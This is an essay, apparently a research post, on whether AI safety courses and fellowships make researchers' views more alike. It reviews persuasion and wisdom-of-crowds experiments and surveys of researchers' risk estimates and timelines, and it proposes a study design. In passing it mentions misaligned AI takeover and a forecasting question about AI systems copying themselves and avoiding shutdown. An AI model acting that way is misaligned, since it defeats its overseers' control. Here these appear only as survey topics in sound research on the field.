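Judges chose to attend Manne's course. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) avoided this self-selection in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* by assigning topics to 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other read and discussed an article on charitable giving for the same length of time. A few days later, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. Among the 495 students whose campus food purchases the researchers could track, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 25% in the meat group and stayed the same in the other.

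All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so students may have been copying them. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) reports a second experiment, in which most of the assistants ate meat. Agreement rose from 37% to 54%, and meat purchases fell from 30% to 23% but barely changed among students outside the classes. The purchase figures come from only 113 of the 730 students who attended, and the comparison students didn't fill in the questionnaire. But the 17-point rise in agreement is close to the 14-point gap between students who discussed meat and the comparison group in the first experiment.

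Assistants' opinions still mattered somewhat. On three questions about meat asked afterward, scored from −3 to +3, students averaged about +0.3 if their assistant had disclosed being vegetarian and about −0.2 if their assistant had disclosed eating meat. This gap is hard to interpret because assistants chose whether to disclose their diets. But even the students whose assistants said they ate meat moved toward the article's conclusion, so not all students can have been deferring to the person leading the discussion.

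The students' opinions shifted but did not become much more alike. On the main question, whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, the average answer rose from −0.15 to +0.48 on the same scale. The standard deviation fell only from 1.66 to 1.61, so measuring the spread of opinions alone would have shown almost no change.

If a mistake in the article pushed many readers in the same direction, their errors may still have become more correlated. An AI safety course could likewise raise ρ, the correlation between its graduates' errors, even if they disagreed as widely as before.

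The philosophy students had enrolled in general courses, so they were less self-selected than people who apply to study AI risk. They also read only one side, although assistants raised objections in discussion. If ten pages of reading and one meeting can move agreement by 14 to 17 points, a 25-hour course could probably move undecided participants at least as far, though it would have less effect on people who already agreed. Whether the change would last is unclear, because the pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from following students for a year as planned.

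### A course that did not change its students

Several studies since the 1980s have found economics students somewhat more self-interested than others. One possible reason is that they spend months on models in which everybody looks after themselves. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does studying economics make you selfish?* with students in four different semester-long intermediate microeconomics courses. Girardi explains in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that the comparison group was a large nutrition class at the same university, the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

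Girardi and colleagues measured selfishness by how students behaved in games rather than relying on self-reports. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023), an economist's blog, they used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with someone who has no say, and a trust game, which measured how far students return a favor. They found no discernible effect on self-interest or on how selfish students expected other people to be. Policy opinions hardly changed either, with a possible exception on immigration.

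The students had chosen their own courses, and most people in intermediate microeconomics have already taken an introductory course. If economics does make people selfish, it might have done so by then. Finding no discernible effect also doesn't rule out a small one.

These results may differ from those of the meat experiments because the article on meat argues that readers should change their minds, while a microeconomics course describes self-interested people without urging students to become self-interested. If so, BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, which spends a week on threats, should change estimates of danger more than ARENA's bootcamp, which mostly teaches engineering.

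Training may also affect people's judgments on subjects it barely covers. Manne's course gave little attention to criminal law, but judges who took it imposed more prison sentences. They may have applied a general economic idea, that harsher penalties deter crime, to cases nobody had discussed with them. Similarly, someone who learns at a bootcamp how AI training can reward the wrong behavior might become more worried about threats the teachers never mentioned.

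### Seeing other people's answers

Participants in courses and fellowships also hear one another's views. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate answers to six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, each alone at a computer, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everybody's individual answers, or nothing.

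When students saw other people's answers, their own became more similar, but the group's overall error hardly fell. The students also became more confident. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who looked for it in the middle was more likely to be wrong.

A piece of algebra shows how people can learn from each other without improving their average:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their answers

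Suppose the right answer is 100, and two people guess 70 and 150. Their average is 110. The individual squared errors average 1,700 and the variance of the guesses is 1,600, and subtracting the second from the first gives the squared error of the average, 100. The two people then compare notes and change their guesses to 100 and 120. Both are now much closer to the truth, and the individual squared errors average 200. But the variance has also fallen, to 100, and the average guess is still 110. An outsider who averages their guesses has gained nothing, even though both people have learned something.

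The Zurich students shared their estimates but not their reasons, and the averages they saw could be badly misleading. The mean first guess for the murders was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The median was 170 and the right answer was 198.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more encouraging result. They put 1,360 people recruited online into 34 groups of 40 and asked them to estimate things like the calories in a pictured meal. Everyone answered alone and then had two chances to revise. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In other groups, 39 people saw only the answer of one randomly chosen central person. The table gives the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of people's first answers.

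| What participants saw | First answer | Last answer |
|---|---|---|
| The average of four other people | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| A central person whose guess pulled toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| A central person whose guess pulled away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Groups with nobody at the center became about 11% more accurate, improving in 12 of 13 trials. People whose answers were further from the truth tended to change them more, which moved the average toward the more accurate answers. The spread of answers fell by about 43%, much more than the error did, so a group can appear to have settled a question when its accuracy has improved only a little.

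In groups with a central person, accuracy depended on whether that person happened to be right, because being accurate on one question hardly predicted being accurate on another. A facilitator or mentor knows the subject and should be right more often than a random stranger, but their mistakes would spread in the same way.

Giving some members of a group more influence than others can make the group's estimates more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that this helps when a few initial guesses are far off. Those guesses distort a simple average, and a highly influential person is unlikely to have made one of them. Forecasts of when AI will do most human work may fit this pattern, since they have no upper limit and someone could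 answer 500 years. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe can't exceed 100%, so extreme answers should distort their average less.

In real discussions, people also give reasons for their answers. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014), students answered 16 factual questions alone, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answered again. Their answers became more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without a discussion did not improve on any. These figures are for individuals. The group's average may have improved less, as the example with two guesses shows.

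Of these experiments, this one is closest to a BlueDot meeting. But a student who knows roughly how tall the tallest building is can correct the others, whereas nobody in a BlueDot group knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Lorenz and colleagues expected people to follow each other even more on questions without a known answer. A three-month fellowship is less like any of these experiments, because its participants talk for weeks and want a good reference from the person at the center. The result with a central person probably applies there too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

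### Writing down a view first

All of these group experiments had people answer alone before they saw anyone else's answer. Without those first answers, the researchers couldn't have measured how far people moved or whether they moved toward the truth. The Delphi method for running expert panels starts the same way. Members give anonymous estimates, often with reasons, and revise them after a moderator shares the group's answers. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and tied in two.

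An AI safety course could ask participants for private estimates before the first reading, between the reading and the meeting, and after the meeting. Suppose the group's average goes from 10% to 20% to 21%, and its standard deviation from 12 points to 11 to 4. The average moved mostly during the reading, while the estimates converged mostly during the discussion. If participants had answered only at the start and the end, the organizers might have attributed both changes to the discussion and tried to fix the wrong part of the course.

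An outsider counting opinions should use the second set of answers, which come from people who know the arguments but haven't yet heard what the others think. These answers still aren't fully independent, because everyone has read the same texts. The third set may be a better guide for the participants themselves if the discussion corrected some mistakes. If each person adds a sentence of explanation, comparing the two sets would show whether people changed their answers because they heard a new argument or only because they learned what the others thought.

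Privacy matters more in a fellowship, because a fellow who knows her mentor will see her estimate might write down the mentor's estimate instead of her own. Program staff could collect the estimates in the first week and keep them from mentors until the mentors have written their reference letters.

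## What surveys show about agreement among safety researchers

Until programs publish such estimates, surveys of researchers already in the field provide some evidence. They cover four kinds of agreement: whether researchers know the same concepts, which threats they think matter, how likely they think catastrophe is, and what they want people to work on. Researchers can agree in one of these ways and disagree in another. For example, two researchers might define instrumental convergence the same way and both work on interpretability, but put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 90%.

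### How likely, and how soon

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work (on dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future) asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. This spread suggests that these people did not all adopt the same estimate from shared teachers.

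Safety researchers' views look more alike when compared with those of people outside the field. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question without the 2100 deadline. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The least worried person at the summit gave the same answer as the median AI researcher. AI advanced a lot between the two surveys, which may explain some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably a selection effect, since someone who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to attend a summit about it.

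Some of the spread in answers comes from the wording of the question. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count a future run by AI systems as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Two people with the same expectations could have given quite different numbers.

Attendees agreed more about when AGI would arrive. The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median attendee gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. In 2023, AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do all human work. The middle half of their answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, according to one reader's estimate from a chart. The attendees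 may have agreed because they had seen the same evidence, or because they relied on the same few forecasters, as many forum users said they did in 2022.

Estimates of the risk were just as scattered before most of the current route into the field existed. In May 2021, a MIRI employee sent two questions to about 117 people at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, and answers ranged from 2% to at least 96%. The other question was about harm from too little technical safety research. The employee had earlier predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give a similar claim more than a 10% chance. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that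 group did, so the employee had overestimated how much colleagues agreed.

The 2021 and 2026 medians can't show a trend, because the questions and samples differ. People also don't always state the probabilities they privately believe. One commenter on the 2021 results had felt uneasy about giving honest numbers in a different survey, for fear of making the community look weird. The commenter answered honestly in the end, but had noticed giving lower numbers in conversation to people likely to be put off by high ones.

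### Which threats, and what to do about them

The summit's organizers also asked whether each kind of risk should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, and the average score was +0.78. The average for takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional main threat, was −0.14. An attendee who thought misaligned AI was the greatest danger could still have given it a low score because it already gets more attention. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources for addressing misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later leaned toward fewer. Only 15% picked technical safety research when asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more money and people.

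One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their outlook and given them a reading list on which prominent figures argued for more work on human takeover. The critic said they had then polled these attendees and reported the results as the views of leaders in the field. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. Both were arguing about whether the reading had produced the agreement. The organizers could have answered this by polling people before the memos went out and again afterward. The same question applies to the whole route into the field.

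For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the way they were recruited raises a similar doubt about this result. Seven of the 25 were chosen because they had published on such topics, and eight came from workshops on subjects like self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and contacts made at MATS, although the interviewers did ask for people who might disagree. Even in this group, researchers split over when AI might start improving itself and whether governments should set red lines. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers were.

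Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* used a more open question and found that only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, which didn't make the top ten concerns. This doesn't contradict the 5% median, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about something that is already happening. But it illustrates how much the framing of a question matters. The summit's attendees disagreed about how to divide resources among threats that many other AI researchers wouldn't have mentioned first.

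The best evidence that researchers go beyond the standard list of threats comes from the survey that used Christiano's essay as an answer option. Of the 135 researchers contacted, 75 responded in August 2020. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to be the cause. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had never appeared in public, which is the kind of addition the vocabulary account predicts.

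Individual answers differed widely. Every scenario got a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. They also weren't very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

In the same survey, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* since their first year in the field. KR had worried that newcomers would be stuck with that book's picture, but most of these researchers had moved away from it. Their shift in the same direction could be a sign of a new shared influence. But the estimates had to add up to a fixed total, so anyone who learned of a plausible new scenario had to lower their estimates for the old ones, even if they found no fault in Bostrom's argument.

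*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts from 2023 and early 2024. The interviewer found more dissent about takeover than expected. Seven experts accepted the traditional takeover story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it, while some put more weight on extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. The interviewer had asked them to answer from their own understanding and avoid deferring to others. The mistakes interviewees thought the field had made included being too insular and not thinking independently enough. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the sample lacked the people most likely to defend the takeover story.

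AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports another survey, in which about 125 alignment researchers answered each question twice, once for themselves and once as they thought the community would. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, and they predicted this ranking accurately. This result fits either account, since researchers may know what is popular because they follow it or because they have argued about it.

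The researchers were much worse at predicting one another's timelines. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought that the community did. So they weren't adopting what they took to be the majority view, though they could still have been deferring to a mentor with longer timelines. A newcomer who deferred to what researchers thought the field believed would have adopted a view that most of the field didn't hold.

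### Knowing the concepts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at whether people who know AI safety concepts worry more about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a major machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their familiarity with terms such as "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

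People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

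The data can't show whether learning the concepts made people worry or worried people looked them up. Joining the AI safety community may also have given some people both the concepts and the concern. That could easily have happened here, because most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the ERA fellowship, where Field was also a fellow.

There were only about ten safety researchers, but a small group can produce a correlation if it differs enough from the other respondents. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27. The published averages imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher also correlates at just under 0.6 with knowing about instrumental convergence, the product of the two, −0.23, is the correlation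 this group would create between knowing the concept and calling the risks overstated. The group could therefore account for the whole result even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

Field also gave each person one of four short readings at random, which allows a causal comparison. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but there was no clear effect. Each reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Schwitzgebel's philosophy students changed their opinions more, but they also discussed their article, and presumably few of them were experts on factory farming.

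### Eight weeks of argument

If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason for skepticism, skeptics should start to worry once they have studied them properly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this by bringing together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts the institute found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

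For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The concerned and skeptical groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In odds, the concerned group's estimate went from about 330 times the skeptics' to about 210 times. Some of that movement had nothing to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

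The two groups agreed about a lot. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that within the next thousand years AI would lead to some very bad outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

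The groups also differed over what should count as evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. Skeptics wanted demonstrations and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. People with different standards can understand each other perfectly and still disagree, as in Elga's version of the Oxford and Harvard story in which the two schools teach different standards of reasoning.

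The project is evidence that people can learn the field's vocabulary without adopting its conclusions. It is weaker evidence about newcomers, because the institute deliberately chose people who already disagreed strongly, and a student with no settled opinion should be easier to persuade. The participants' careers also did not depend on the other side's approval, while a fellow's career may depend on a mentor's.

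The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer should narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Both groups also found it informative whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is more likely to be because people expect trusted peers to be responding to new information than because they want to fit in. Either way, members of a group would tend to change their views together.

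### When forecasts move together

In November 2026, two forecasting groups sharply shortened their timelines within days of each other. One was the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and publishes regular updates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In August, the group reported that its forecasts had become only slightly shorter.

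The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10 reported that all its authors now thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed its development. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Nine days later, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

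What these forecasters had learned years earlier could explain why they started with short timelines, but not why those timelines suddenly changed between August and November. New evidence explains the change much better. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

Training could still have affected how much they changed their views. Someone who has long expected AI to accelerate AI research will probably take such an estimate more seriously than someone who finds the idea strange. Comparing how people with different training change their forecasts over the same period could help test this. Suppose in August 2026 Ines expected this kind of AI in four years and Tomas expected it in 20. If by November Ines expects it in two years and Tomas in ten, both have halved the expected wait, and the news probably affected them equally.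 If Ines expects it in two years but Tomas still expects it in 20, her course may have taught her to see the news as important, or his lab may have taught him to ignore it.

New evidence can also lead people to make the same mistake. If the estimate of the company's speedup is too high, everyone who relied on it will have shortened their timelines too much, regardless of what they read in a course.

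Changes like these make it risky to compare surveys from different years. If someone repeated the summit's poll now and found that the dates were earlier and closer together, they might attribute the change to the fellowships when the news had caused it.

### What a wide spread can hide

The summit's attendees could share a blind spot even though their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. If they had all overlooked a route to catastrophe that should have added ten percentage points to their estimates, every answer would be ten points too low, but the spread would be the same.

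The standard deviation of the 59 answers was about 24 points. If all the errors are unrelated, the average should typically be off by about 3 points (24 divided by the square root of 59). If there is also a shared error with a typical size of 12 points, ρ is about 0.2. By the effective-number formula, the 59 answers are then worth fewer than five independent opinions, and their average is typically off by about 12 points. The survey would look the same in both cases, because a shared error doesn't change the differences between answers.

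In recent forecasts of AI progress, groups with quite different opinions about AI mostly erred in the same direction, so their mistakes did not cancel out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than happened, though the experts came closer. Todd's own forecasts had also been too slow. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

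That mistake can't have come from an AI safety course, since most superforecasters and members of the public have never taken one. Outsiders can thus miss the same problem as researchers in the field, and then consulting them wouldn't reveal it. They would help more with flaws that ten graduates all miss because of their shared curriculum.

### The missing study

The closest thing to a before-and-after study of AI safety teaching is a pair of identical polls taken before and after an event of about an hour at Harvard in March 2026. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across the two polls. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming nobody impeded the AI companies, rose from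 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same band.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, raising them by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Their confidence in their answers also rose more than other people's. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Before the talk, estimates had no clear relationship to how much people already knew, but afterward those who knew less tended to give higher numbers. A fellowship that taught mostly experienced people might therefore change their estimates much less than an introductory course would change newcomers'.

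Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and one of them was the speaker. They polled people again immediately after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree even though the poll was anonymous. Nobody knows whether the change lasted a week.

A study of a fellowship could ask the same questions of the last applicants each stream admitted and the first it rejected. Applicants who were narrowly rejected should be similar to the fellows in skill and commitment, unlike the average rejected applicant. Better still, mentors could rate a group of borderline candidates as equally good and choose among them by lottery.

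Researchers from outside the program would collect the first answers after people had applied but before anyone learned whether they had been accepted. Selectors and mentors would never see individual answers. Everyone would answer again at the end of the fellowship and a year later. The organizers should pay people to reply, since rejected applicants have little other reason to respond.

The questionnaire would cover all four kinds of agreement, with a short test of concepts, a ranking of threats with space to add new ones, and an estimate of the probability of catastrophe under a fixed definition. People would say which step in the argument they doubted most and what they would work on if funding were guaranteed. They would also assess a short argument containing a deliberate flaw, with a different argument each time. Mentors would answer the same questions, to show whether fellows' views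 moved toward those of their own mentor or those of mentors in general.

If fellows' average estimate rose four points more than the near-miss group's, a study of one round might not detect the difference. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so each group could realistically have about 60 people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the study would probably miss a difference smaller than about eight points. Combining four rounds would lower that threshold to about four points. A single round could reliably detect a narrowing of opinion only if the fellows' spread ended up about 30% smaller than the other group's.

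Many near-miss applicants will join another fellowship instead. If a third do, and it affects them the same way, a true effect of nine points will look like six. Researchers should still keep those people in the comparison group, because dropping them would remove the most determined applicants from that group but not from the accepted group.

Most people in both groups will already have taken a course and read the forums, so the study would measure only what the fellowship adds. A second study could start earlier, with borderline applicants to an introductory course such as BlueDot's.

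The homogenization account would look right if fellows moved toward their own mentors' estimates and found the planted flaw no more often than the near-miss group. The vocabulary account would look right if fellows found the flaw more often, added threats of their own and moved in different directions. If they moved toward their mentors but also got better at finding flaws, that would suggest the fellowship had improved each person's judgment and made their remaining mistakes more alike.
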